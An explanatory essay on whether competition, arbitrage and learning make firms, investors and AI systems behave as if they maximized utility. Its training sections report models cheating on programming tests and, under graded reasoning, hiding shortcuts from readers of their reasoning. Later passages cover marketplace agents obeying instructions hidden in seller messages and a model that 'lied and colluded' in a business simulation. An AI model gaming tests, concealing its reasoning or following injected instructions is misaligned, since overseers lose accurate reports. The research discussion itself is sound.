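
In a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, random earnings raise or lower a firm's cash reserve, and the firm fails if the reserve runs out. The owners, who prefer money now to money later, get the most value from the firm by withdrawing everything above a certain level. The reserve therefore never exceeds that level, and a run of bad luck eventually uses it up. A firm that maximizes profit in this sense is certain to fail, while one that lets its reserve keep growing has some chance of lasting forever. After a long enough time, practically all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximize profit.

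A small example shows the size of this effect. Suppose a firm starts with a reserve of 5 and each year has a 60 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 40 percent chance of losing 1. If it keeps everything it earns, it has an 87 percent chance of never failing. If the owners withdraw whatever exceeds 5, it is certain to fail, after 74 years on average. This assumes that nobody rescues a failing firm with new capital. Failure also takes a long time, so the example hardly shows that profit maximizers are rare today. But it does contradict Friedman's assumption that firms that maximize returns are the ones that stay in business.

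Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that if all investors save the same share of their wealth, those who maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, using accurate probabilities, end up with nearly all of it. If nobody in the market follows that rule, accuracy may not help. Suppose a player in the betting game has utility equal to the square root of her wealth. If she knows that she wins 60 percent of the time, she stakes 38 percent of her wealth, which hardly grows. If she wrongly believes that she wins only 55 percent of the time, she stakes 19.8 percent, which is almost exactly the stake that makes wealth grow fastest. Her mistake offsets her taste for risk, so she gets richer than someone with the same taste who knows the true odds.

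In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni reached a more encouraging conclusion with a model in which investors also choose how much to save. He assumed that all investors are equally patient and that markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims on every possible event. Under these conditions, investors who make accurate predictions drive out those who don't, whatever their attitude to risk. People who disagree about the chance of an event bet against each other, and over time wealth moves to those who were right more often.

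Blume and Easley generalized this in their 2006 paper *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* If markets are complete and the economy's total resources stay within bounds, an investor's long-run survival depends only on patience and beliefs. Each investor's score is the logarithm of their discount factor (the weight they put on next year's utility relative to this year's) minus a measure of how far their probabilities are from the true ones. Anyone with a lower score than someone else eventually loses almost everything. An investor who knows that an event has a 60 percent chance each year and has a discount factor of 0.95 scores −0.051. One who thinks the chance is 50 percent but has a discount factor of 0.98 scores −0.020 − 0.020 = −0.040. The second investor eventually holds almost all the wealth, despite having less accurate beliefs.

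Blume and Easley found that when markets are incomplete, as real ones are, investors with worse beliefs may survive or even take over. These two later results also give Friedman only limited support because they assume that every investor maximizes expected utility, and address only which beliefs survive. They don't show that competition turns non-maximizers into maximizers.

In 1994, the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued that rational choice theory works best where the environment leaves people little choice. A firm in a fiercely competitive industry must keep its costs down or go out of business, so we can predict its behavior from its situation while knowing almost nothing about its managers. A consumer choosing between a holiday and a new sofa faces no such pressure. That would explain why the theory of the firm has been more successful than the theory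 of the consumer. It also means that the model succeeds largely because of the situation, so we can't expect the same people to look like maximizers without that pressure.

### Training as a selection process

Developers usually begin by training a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Then many of them use reinforcement learning, which repeats a short cycle:

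1. The system makes several attempts at a task. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. A grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a person, a set of tests that a program has to pass, or another model trained to imitate human judgments.
3. An algorithm adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

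Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) explains how the basic method assigns credit. It strengthens each action according to the rewards that follow it, with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. Language models typically get a single score at the end of an attempt, and then every step gets the same credit, including useless ones. Similarly, a firm that succeeds because of one good product keeps its bad accounting system.

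Suppose an AI system in training uses a careful method to write programs in 49.5 percent of its attempts and a hasty one in another 49.5 percent. In the remaining 1 percent it cheats, by writing a program that returns the answers the tests expect. The careful method passes the tests 80 percent of the time, the hasty one 60 percent, and cheating 100 percent. As an idealization, let each round of training multiply a method's share of attempts by its pass rate divided by the average pass rate. The careful method soon displaces the hasty one, as low-cost firms displace high-cost ones in a market. But cheating also grows, to 15 percent of attempts after ten rounds and 64 percent after twenty. Real training algorithms take noisier steps and adjust parameters that all the methods share.

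Training is in some ways a better source of variation than a market, because a system can attempt the same task thousands of times under the same conditions, which no industry can do. But all the attempts come from one pretrained system, and in the calculation above a method that starts with a share of zero stays at zero. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) suggests that many current models finish training without ever happening to try certain shortcuts that would have earned them higher scores.

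Traits also last better in AI systems than in firms. Parameters stay fixed until someone changes them, and developers can copy them exactly, whereas a firm's habits may leave with its employees. But it is less clear what the lasting trait is. The training algorithm strengthens whatever computation produced the successful action, and that computation may produce quite different behavior on another task. *The behavioral selection model* calls such computations cognitive patterns, and treats training as changing how much influence they have on the system's behavior.

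The biggest difference is that profit both measures a firm's success and pays for its growth, while training has no built-in link between the behavior it strengthens and what developers want. Developers choose a grader, and the algorithm strengthens whatever the grader scores highly, whether or not they would approve of it. If training supports any as-if claim, it is that the system behaves, during training, as if it were trying to get high scores. The further claim that the system behaves as if it shared its developers' aims fails wherever the scores don't reflect those aims.

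Reinforcement learning can adjust an AI system thousands of times in the time a firm needs to prepare its annual accounts, but developers stop long before the system's behavior earns the highest possible score from the grader. *The behavioral selection model* therefore compares training to updating a belief on new evidence, where the initial belief is what the system was likely to do after pretraining and the evidence is how well a behavior scores. Training may thus favor a behavior that was likely after pretraining and scores fairly well over an unlikely one that would score perfectly.

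Selection of an AI system stops when its training stops. A firm faces competition for as long as it exists, and if it becomes careless, it soon loses money. Most AI systems keep the same parameters after release, so making an expensive mistake doesn't make a system less likely to repeat it. Customers may leave, and developers may consider their complaints when training the next system, but that pressure is slower and acts on a different system. Some developers continue training on tasks from actual use, which makes the process more like market competition. Otherwise, the argument from selection applies only to behavior on tasks like those in training, and systems can fail in new ways on other tasks.

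Satz and Ferejohn's point also applies to AI systems. When a task has a clear test and one good solution, a well-trained system has little choice, so the ideal-agent model should predict its behavior. A system that runs a business for a month can do acceptably well in many more ways, and its training may have done little to narrow them down.

### Whether training produces systems that pursue reward

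Selection for high scores could produce a system that pursues high scores, or one that pursues something else that usually comes with them. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that the first outcome is unlikely. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

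Turner imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to the can, which are computations about trash. Later the robot may learn that it could press the button itself. Turner argued that by then it would have no reason to, because doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash on the floor. Some mathematical results guarantee that reinforcement learning ends in the highest possible reward, but they assume that the agent explores every option, and a robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

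He had two replies to the objection that training selects for reward and must therefore produce agents that pursue it. First, evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet people mostly want other things. Second, training that selects for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

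In the discussion below the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed. He expected that once a system understands its situation well, it will get more reward by pursuing reward than by trying to complete the task, so training will gradually favor pursuing reward. He also thought people were a poor comparison, because much more goes on in a human brain than a search for reward. Lukas Finnveden made the objection more precise with a case in which people score a system's answers and their scores always differ slightly from what they want. A system that works out what will please the graders can nearly always score slightly higher than one that does the task. Turner's red object is a perfect stand-in for the goal, but hardly any stand-in is perfect in practice. Steve Byrnes took a middle position. He thought training might produce a reward optimizer but need not, depending on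 the algorithm and on the goals the system develops early on.

Finnveden's objection is strong because it needs only small, frequent errors in the scores, and graders make such errors all the time.

Systems trained since then do exploit their graders. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) uses openly available models to repeat an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. In the original experiment, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. In the repeat, cheating appeared consistently across models and settings, but the wider misbehavior was severe on some tests and absent on others.

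Turner has replied that cheating on a test is different from pursuing reward for its own sake. A system that writes a program to return the expected answers has found an unintended way to do the task, and may not be pursuing the score. Systems have rarely tampered with the reward itself, even when experimenters made it easy. But he has conceded to his critics that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so that training can strengthen thoughts about reward they already have. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022.

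Redwood Research sees early signs of something like reward-seeking in some current models, but argues that selection doesn't single out reward as the goal. A system might aim for a high score for the whole attempt, the most credit for its current action, or being the system that developers release. These goals can produce the same behavior in training. To tell them apart, developers could run what Redwood Research calls an honest test, truthfully offering a system control over its own reward in a sealed environment. The test works only if the system believes the offer. In that case, a system that aims for reward should accept, while one that aims to be released should decline, since accepting would count against release.

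*The behavioral selection model* adds two more possibilities. A system might have some long-term goal and seek high scores only to keep its influence, or it might have a patchwork of narrow motivations, each of which earns high scores on one kind of task. The patchwork matters most for the ideal-agent model because such a system may have no single utility function. A wide variety of training tasks would favor a general goal, since a patchwork would have no motivation suited to a new kind of task. If developers use only a few kinds of grader, one motivation for each may be enough to earn high scores. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that systems with nearly identical behavior in training can behave very differently after release, depending on their motivations.

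In 2021 the researcher John Wentworth proposed a program to settle such questions with what he calls selection theorems. A selection theorem would show what kind of agent a given process favors across a broad range of environments, including what the agent's goals are about and whether it keeps a model of the world separate from those goals. Small examples include Kelly's rule, which derives logarithmic utility from repeated betting, and the arguments that an agent nobody can money-pump must have consistent preferences. These results mostly concern behavior, and Wentworth wants theorems about internal structure too. The work on markets suggests that such theorems will need narrow conditions, since changing how investors save was enough to reverse the conclusion about whether markets favor investors with accurate beliefs.

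### When the grader can see the reasoning

One of Google's training runs shows what can happen when selection acts on a measure of behavior instead of the behavior itself. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), uses the run to estimate how training affects the reasoning a model writes before it answers. During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

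The shortcuts themselves did not become rarer. Features of the answers associated with shortcuts increased by 26 percent. If shortcuts increased at the same rate, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The figures come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

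Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was becoming more honest. Developers can avoid this direct pressure by leaving the reasoning ungraded, but that may not always be enough. In the 2026 replication of the Anthropic experiment, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's output had a similar effect. The model learned to cheat while writing as if it were solving the problem, presumably because ordinary-sounding reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written.

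## Whether inconsistent choosers are exploited and corrected

Competition and training can make a population look rational by favoring some firms or behaviors over others. Individuals might also become more rational by learning from their losses. Others can profit from a person's inconsistent preferences, and after a few losses the person may notice the inconsistency and correct it. Economists have used this argument to explain why ordinary people might come to behave as if they maximized utility. Some AI researchers expect advanced AI systems to become consistent for much the same reason.

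### A money pump with three paintings

Suppose a collector prefers painting A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a little more than $1 to exchange any painting for one she prefers. She owns A. A dealer who charges $1 per trade offers her C for A, then B for C, and then A for B. She accepts all three offers, so she owns A again and is $3 poorer. After a hundred rounds she has lost $300. This can't happen to a collector with transitive preferences, because she pays only to move up her ranking, and moving up never leads back to where she started.

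The money pump works only if the dealer knows what the chooser prefers, has the paintings to offer, and can keep coming back. The chooser must also keep the same preferences and judge each offer without thinking about later ones.

A collector who looks ahead can sometimes stop the pump. Suppose she knows that the dealer will make his three offers in order and leave for good if she refuses one. She also knows that if she holds B, she will exchange it for A. Exchanging C for B would therefore leave her with A in the end, and she prefers C to A, so she refuses the second offer. She has paid $1 in total, for an exchange she wanted.

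In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed that a more persistent dealer can pump her anyway. Suppose the dealer visits three times, whatever she answers, and always offers the painting she prefers to the one she has. On the third visit she will accept, since she has no later offers to consider. If she has C on the second visit, accepting will eventually leave her with A and refusing with B, so she accepts. If she still has A on the second visit, accepting will leave her with B and refusing with C, so again she accepts. On the first visit, accepting therefore leads to A and refusing to B. She prefers A, so she accepts, and she ends with A and $3 less even though she foresaw every offer. She can still escape by changing her preferences, by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to it, or by avoiding the dealer.

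### What people learn from losing money

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, ran money pumps on people who showed preference reversals. Suppose a participant prefers the safer of two bets but prices it at $4 and the riskier one at $6. An experimenter can sell her the riskier bet for $6, exchange it for the safer one, and buy that from her for $4, leaving her with no bet and $2 less than she started with.

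*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that Chu and Chu's participants quickly stopped reversing their preferences when each reversal cost them money, and that they also avoided reversals with new pairs of bets. Later experiments by Todd Cherry, Jason Shogren and others found that this learning carried over to hypothetical gambles with outcomes such as seeing a grizzly bear. People could also learn from made-up examples, without losing any money. They changed mainly by putting lower prices on the riskier bets.

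Loomes and colleagues doubt that these results explain much about ordinary markets. Chu and Chu forced people to make the losing trades, and the losses came within minutes of the mistake. Outside the laboratory, open money pumping happens mostly through confidence tricks, which people probably avoid by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door. Such a rule works equally well for people with circular preferences, so avoiding exploitation is weak evidence of consistent preferences.

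Trading can also make people more consistent without a money pump. In 2003 the economist John List reported on collectors at sports-card shows. He gave each person one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Without an endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because you own it, about half should have agreed. Dealers and frequent traders came close to that, while occasional traders swapped much less often. List tested separately whether this was only because people who are less attached to their possessions are more likely to become traders, and found that experience itself reduced the effect. But experience didn't make traders consistent in every way. In 2002 he had found that even professional card dealers sometimes valued a set of cards less when it included extra, inferior cards.

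Loomes and colleagues compared two inconsistencies in the same market. They had 175 students buy and sell two bets in groups of five or seven, running each auction six times. One bet gave a 19 percent chance of £18 and the other an 81 percent chance of £4. In the first round, students asked on average £1.46 more to sell the riskier bet than they offered to buy it. By the sixth round, the gap had fallen to £0.53. Among the traders whose bids and asks set the market price, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

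Preference reversals did not become rarer. In the first round, 59 students set a higher selling price on the bet they later turned down, and in the sixth round 61 did. The figures for buying prices were 49 and 53. Each student chose between the bets only once, at the end, so the experiment can't rule out that repeated choosing would have made reversals rarer.

Some earlier results that looked like learning may have had another cause. People in repeated auctions tend to move their bids toward the last market price, even when it has no bearing on what the good is worth to them. In 1996 Cox and Grether used selling auctions in which the second-lowest asking price became the market price. Asking prices therefore drifted down toward it, and those for riskier bets had the most room to fall. This alone would make preference reversals less common, even if no one noticed a mistake. Loomes and colleagues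 reduced the problem by using the median price.

Their explanation for the difference is that only some mistakes hurt people in a market. A student who asks too high a price out of a bargaining habit may miss a sale at a price she would have liked, and can learn from that. A student who prices the riskier bet by starting from its £18 prize gets no sign that her price conflicts with the choice she would make between the bets. If this is right, we should expect people to correct the errors that cost them money and to remain inconsistent elsewhere.

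### Why arbitrage can leave prices wrong

Most people never meet anyone who tries to use them as a money pump, but professional traders can exploit their mistakes through market prices. Friedman argued in another 1953 essay, on exchange rates, that speculators who drive prices away from their correct level must on the whole buy high and sell low, so they lose money to better-informed traders. Those traders buy what is underpriced and sell what is overpriced, and this arbitrage should bring prices back.

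De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, showed how rational investors can fail to correct other investors' mistakes. Their model includes "noise traders," whose mistaken beliefs change unpredictably. Suppose a share is worth $100 to anyone who can hold it forever, but noise traders have pushed its price to $110. A rational investor who has to close her position within a year expects the price to fall to $105, so she expects to gain about $5 by betting against the share. But if the noise traders become more optimistic and the price rises to $125, she loses $15. In the model, the size of her bet is proportional to her expected gain divided by the variance of the price. If the noise traders make the price swings twice as large, she bets a quarter as much for the same expected gain. The price can therefore stay wrong even when everyone knows exactly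 what the share will pay.

Noise traders may even earn more on average than rational investors. They create much of the market's risk, but if they are usually optimistic, they also hold more of the risky asset and so earn more of the reward for bearing that risk. Higher average returns don't guarantee survival, as the example of the bettors who staked everything shows. Still, a trader who profits from her mistakes has little reason to correct them. The argument depends on rational investors having to sell fairly soon, and an investor who could wait indefinitely would have less to fear from noise traders.

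### Omohundro's argument about AI

Omohundro (2008) predicted in *The basic AI drives* that AI systems able to improve themselves would clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and try to act approximately as economic theory recommends. He argued that an inconsistent system can lose resources without gaining anything, whether to other agents or through circumstances. Since resources help with almost any goal, a system that can change itself has a reason to remove the inconsistency.

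*AI prediction case study 5* objects that a system can be vulnerable to loss without having a drive to become consistent. A system that doesn't yet maximize expected utility may tolerate small avoidable losses that a maximizer would find intolerable. It might also consider becoming consistent dangerous if it doesn't understand itself well. People are vulnerable to tricks such as extended warranties, but they rarely lose money repeatedly to the same blatant scheme, so the pressure on them to become fully consistent is weak.

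Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives an example in which consistency looks bad to an inconsistent AI system. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. To make the successor consistent, it has to leave out one of these preferences, for example by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, which by the first system's preferences is paying for a worse outcome.

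The best defense of Omohundro's conclusion relies on developers' efforts rather than on the system wanting consistency. Developers work hard to make systems competent, abandon the ones that do badly, and increasingly use AI to improve other AI. If being easy to exploit makes a system less competent, this work should make systems harder to exploit. Three objections remain even if we accept this argument.

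### Objections from Shah, Thornley and Bales

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a function that assigns 1 to every complete history in which it twitches at every moment and 0 to every other history. The same method works for the collector if we count a painting at different visits as different outcomes, which is also what removed the cycle in Jack's preferences. If Shah is right, we can't predict anything about what an AI system will do just from knowing that it will behave as if it maximized expected utility.

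The usual reply is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. If a system cares only about how much money its shop has at the end of the year, then paying $3 to end up where it began is a mistake. Bales accepts this reply but thinks it has a drawback. People hoped to use the money-pump argument to predict the behavior of advanced AI from very little information, but the reply requires them to know roughly what the system wants first. We might learn that from how developers train it, or argue that successful systems probably have simple goals. Either way, we may learn more from what we know about its goals than from the claim that it maximizes expected utility.

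The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that a system can avoid sure losses without complete preferences. Suppose a traveler prefers a trip to Rome to the same trip with $50 less in her pocket, but doesn't rank either one against a hiking trip. A trader could move her from Rome to the hike, and then from the hike to Rome with $50 less, because neither trade gives her something she ranks below what she has. She can prevent this by never taking an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second trade because she has already given up Rome with the full amount. She ends up with the hike, which she doesn't consider worse than Rome, and her preferences are still incomplete.

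A defender can answer that someone who follows this rule behaves like a person with complete preferences. She gave up Rome for the hike and then refused Rome with $50 less, as we'd expect if she liked the hike best. Bales, who is interested only in modeling behavior, suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose. But if the same person had started with the hike, she might have exchanged it for Rome with $50 less, and we would have inferred the opposite ranking. We can find a complete ranking that fits her choices after she has made them, but it may not help us predict them beforehand. Her rule also works only if she remembers what she has turned down.

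Bales's own objection is partly about von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. He reports that nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate it. For example, a system that considers some catastrophe infinitely bad would pay a penny to remove a 10 percent chance of it, a 0.01 percent chance, or any smaller one. Each penny reduces the risk, so the system suffers no guaranteed loss. It could avoid every money pump and still not maximize expected utility. Bales suggests that modelers might assume continuity to keep the model manageable, as long as they remember that they have done so.

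He also doubts that avoiding every money pump is worth the trouble. On a company board, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Each of them can be consistent, but the board's majority votes form a cycle. Companies face fierce competition and still let boards vote this way, presumably because hardly anyone exploits the cycles or because voting has other advantages. People who take advantage of others usually rely on lies, threats or better information, which also work on consistent victims. Developers may therefore protect a system better by teaching it to recognize fraud than by making its preferences consistent. Full consistency may also take more computation than any system has.

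The strongest answer to Bales is the weaker claim that attempts to make AI systems competent probably push them toward consistency, especially in situations that they often meet and in which someone is likely to exploit them. Bales largely accepts this claim, and it fits the evidence that people corrected the errors that cost them money. But it gives us little reason to expect consistency in the rare, very high-stakes situations that worry people most about advanced AI.

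### Who exploits AI systems, and who learns from it

Some AI systems already run businesses, and customers have tried hard to take advantage of them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the AI company's language model, Claude, ran a small shop in its San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs, which tests AI systems. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees.

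The shop lost money in the first phase. Anthropic found that employees could easily talk the model into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. The model also sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid, and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. When an employee pointed out that 99 percent of the customers were getting the 25 percent employee discount, the model agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

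Customers simply asked the model for things and it gave them away, so nobody had to find a cycle in its preferences. A utility function that puts a high value on pleasing customers might fit much of this behavior, and Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful caused it. More consistent preferences would not necessarily have saved the shop, since a shopkeeper with consistent preferences can still lose money.

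For the second phase, Anthropic used newer versions of Claude, showed the model what it had paid for each item, and let it collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making the model check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Another copy of Claude acted as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop money too.

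Weeks with losses largely disappeared, partly because employees got tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the two AI systems were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system, and they talked it into giving away its whole inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

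In 2025, Microsoft researchers tested AI agents in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The buyers tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as having a better product. Some models also paid dishonest sellers who hid instructions in their messages, while others resisted. A buyer whose choice depends on who answers first has no fixed ranking of the products, so fast sellers were exploiting an inconsistency. Microsoft published the code so that other researchers could test their own agents, but trading in the simulated market doesn't retrain the buyers.

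In all these cases, people did most of the learning. Anthropic changed the model's tools and instructions and replaced it with newer versions, but didn't train it on the shop's losses. A system that keeps the same parameters can learn from a loss only by keeping a record of it, and such records can be unreliable. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Google's Gemini model, which Andon Labs had put in charge of a Stockholm café, ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. An Andon employee explained that the model forgets old orders once they no longer fit in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Such a system couldn't reliably follow Thornley's rule either.

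AI systems may be easier to exploit with a money pump than people are. A would-be exploiter can question one copy of a system thousands of times to find out what it prefers, then make offers to another copy that has no memory of the questions. A trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. Developers can also fix every copy at once, but only after they notice the trick, and they are most likely to notice tricks that cause large or frequent losses.

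Newer models may also be harder to cheat. In July 2026, Andon Labs had several models run a simulated vending business for a year. Claude Opus 5 "lied and colluded" its way to the best result so far, according to a TechCrunch post in LampLighter (2026), *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine*. But making money is easier in a simulation than in an office full of people who want free things, and a model can exploit others well without having consistent preferences itself.

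## How markets can look rational when their members are not

A third defense of the as-if model, unlike selection and learning, doesn't depend on changes in who is in a market or how they behave. The theory of markets mostly predicts totals, such as how much rice a city buys after the price goes up, and a total can match the theory even if the individual choices behind it don't. Individual irregularities may cancel out in the total, or limits on what people can do may override them.

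### Becker's random shoppers

Gary Becker's 1962 article "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory" makes the best-known case that markets can look rational when their members are not. Suppose a shopper has $100 to spend on rice and beans, which both cost $1 a pound. She has no preferences, so she picks at random among the combinations that cost exactly $100. Any amount of rice from 0 to 100 pounds is equally likely, and on average she buys 50. If the price of rice doubles, she can afford at most 50 pounds, and her average falls to 25. Her average demand slopes down, as textbooks predict, although she isn't maximizing anything.

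In *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, Peck (2004) simulated such shoppers in a spreadsheet. Of the 14 whose choices he lists, 4 bought less of a good when its price fell from $2 to $1. But the average across all 43 shoppers was 14.5 units at $4, 22.7 at $2, and 42.6 at $1.

The higher price of rice also makes the random shopper poorer, which could by itself explain why she buys less of it. To remove this effect, Becker gave her enough extra income to afford her old average purchase. That purchase, 50 pounds of rice at $2 and 50 of beans at $1, costs $150. With that income, she buys anywhere from 0 to 75 pounds of rice, or 37.5 on average, which is still less than 50.

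Individual shoppers in this example often fail the consistency test for revealed preference, even though the average purchases pass it. Among shoppers who happened to buy exactly 50 pounds of each good before the price change, a third now buy more than 50 pounds of rice. They could have bought this new combination earlier for less than $100 but didn't, and they now choose it even though they can still afford the old one. No fixed ranking that places more above less is consistent with both choices.

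Becker also considered households that keep buying what they bought before as long as they can. Households that used to buy more than 50 pounds of rice can no longer afford that much with $150. If they keep buying the same amount of beans, they have to buy less rice, so average rice purchases fall in this case too.

The random choices don't have to be equally likely. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, supposes that a shopper with income I spends a random share s of it on rice, at price p. She buys sI/p pounds. If the average share is m, the average purchase is

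mI/p,

which falls as the price rises. A utility maximizer who always spent the share m on rice would buy exactly this amount. In Becker's case, the average shopper looks like someone whose utility is the square root of pounds of rice times pounds of beans.

The argument requires that the shares don't change with the price. Suppose people with $100 spend an average of $20 on a wine that costs $10 a bottle. If the price rises to $20, they take it as a sign of quality and spend an average of $50, so their average purchase rises from 2 bottles to 2.5.

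Becker wanted to protect economic theory from critics of its psychological assumptions, but his result also weakens the evidence for that theory. Murray (2024), in *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*, quotes Becker's conclusion that households behave as if they were rational and also as if they were irrational, because the main evidence for the first claim supports the second equally well. If we judge theories only by their predictions, as Friedman wanted, downward-sloping demand gives us no reason to prefer utility maximization to random choice.

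In *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), the statistician Cosma Shalizi finds it strange to keep the assumption that individuals are rational because it has turned out to be superfluous. He adds that without it, economists would lose their grounds for inferring people's welfare from what they buy. If a tax leads shoppers to buy less rice, we can learn something about how much they valued it if they have real preferences, but not if they choose at random.

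Experimenters have since used random choice as a benchmark. Ivan Moscati and Paola Tubaro survey six such experiments in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (2011) and judge the as-if defense "weak." One reason to make the comparison is that consistency tests can be easy to pass. The shopper described earlier had 10 to spend each week on two goods whose prices, 1 and 2, traded places in the second week. If she had picked at random both times, she would have failed the test only one time in nine.

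### Who sets the prices?

Later in 1962, Israel Kirzner replied that Becker's shoppers take prices as given, so someone on the supply side still has to set prices and respond sensibly to what happens (as summarized by Langlois, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, 2009). Suppose 100 of the shoppers face sellers with 5,000 pounds of rice. At $2 a pound they buy about 2,500 pounds, leaving half the rice unsold. The price reaches $1, where everything sells, only if some seller notices the surplus and cuts the price. Peter Boettke and Frédéric Sautet, who reprinted the debate in a 2009 edition of Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* (1960), take Kirzner's point to be that Becker had tacitly assumed people with goals. Becker answered in 1963, and neither man persuaded the other.

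Three decades later, Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, let random choosers set the prices too. They replaced human traders with programs in a double auction, a market in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and a trade takes place when a bid and an offer meet. The programs picked their bids and offers at random, except that no buyer could bid more than the good was worth to it and no seller could offer to sell below its cost.

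The main measure was allocative efficiency, which *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) defines as the gains from trade that traders achieve divided by the largest gains they could have achieved. With the limit in place, efficiency was close to 100 percent. Gode and Sunder concluded that this efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction, regardless of the traders' motives or intelligence.

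A small market shows how this can happen. Suppose two buyers value a good at $10 and $6, and two sellers have costs of $3 and $7. The best outcome is for the $10 buyer to trade with the $3 seller, for a gain of $7. Random traders may instead pair the $10 buyer with the $7 seller and the $6 buyer with the $3 seller. Each trade then gains $3, for a total of $6, or 86 percent of the maximum. This is the worst possible result if traders keep bidding until no permitted trade is left.

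The limit on bids explains much of the result, and it is stricter than a budget. A budget stops a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but not from paying $10 for something worth $6 to her. Because the programs could never make a trade that left them worse off, they had some rationality built in.

The simulated traders also got many chances to trade. In the original simulation, each trade cancelled all outstanding bids and offers, so everyone who still had something to trade drew a new number. In *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, Marco LiCalzi and Paolo Pellizzari removed this feature and found that forbidding losing trades was no longer enough to make the market efficient. LiCalzi and coauthors had to replicate the original results to find out how much they depended on the trading protocol. According to *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence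 Behavior*, this dependence had gone unnoticed.

In 1997 the computer scientists Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten criticized a different part of the result, showing that random traders bring the average price close to the competitive one only when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical. Suppose 11 sellers each have one unit that cost them $50, and 10 buyers each value a unit at $150. With real competition the price should fall to about $50, because the seller who is about to be left out will undercut the others. If sellers ask random prices from $50 to $200 and buyers bid random prices up to $150, they will trade at prices between $50 and $150, with an average near $100. Every buyer still gets a unit, so efficiency is 100 percent even though the average price is far above the competitive one. Cliff and Bruten got prices much closer to the competitive level from programs that adjusted their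 profit margins in response to other traders' bids and offers, which takes only a little learning.

So a market's rules can partly replace the sensible sellers Kirzner asked for. The rules can get goods to the people who value them most, but they don't reliably produce the right price. Sunder (2022), in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, likewise holds that some market outcomes are robust to traders' intelligence and others are sensitive to it.

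### When errors don't cancel

Becker's shoppers are easy to predict as a group because they choose independently of one another. The standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of a single shopper's rice purchase is about 29 pounds, while for the average of 10,000 shoppers it is 0.29 pounds. But averaging more people together doesn't remove errors that they tend to make in the same direction.

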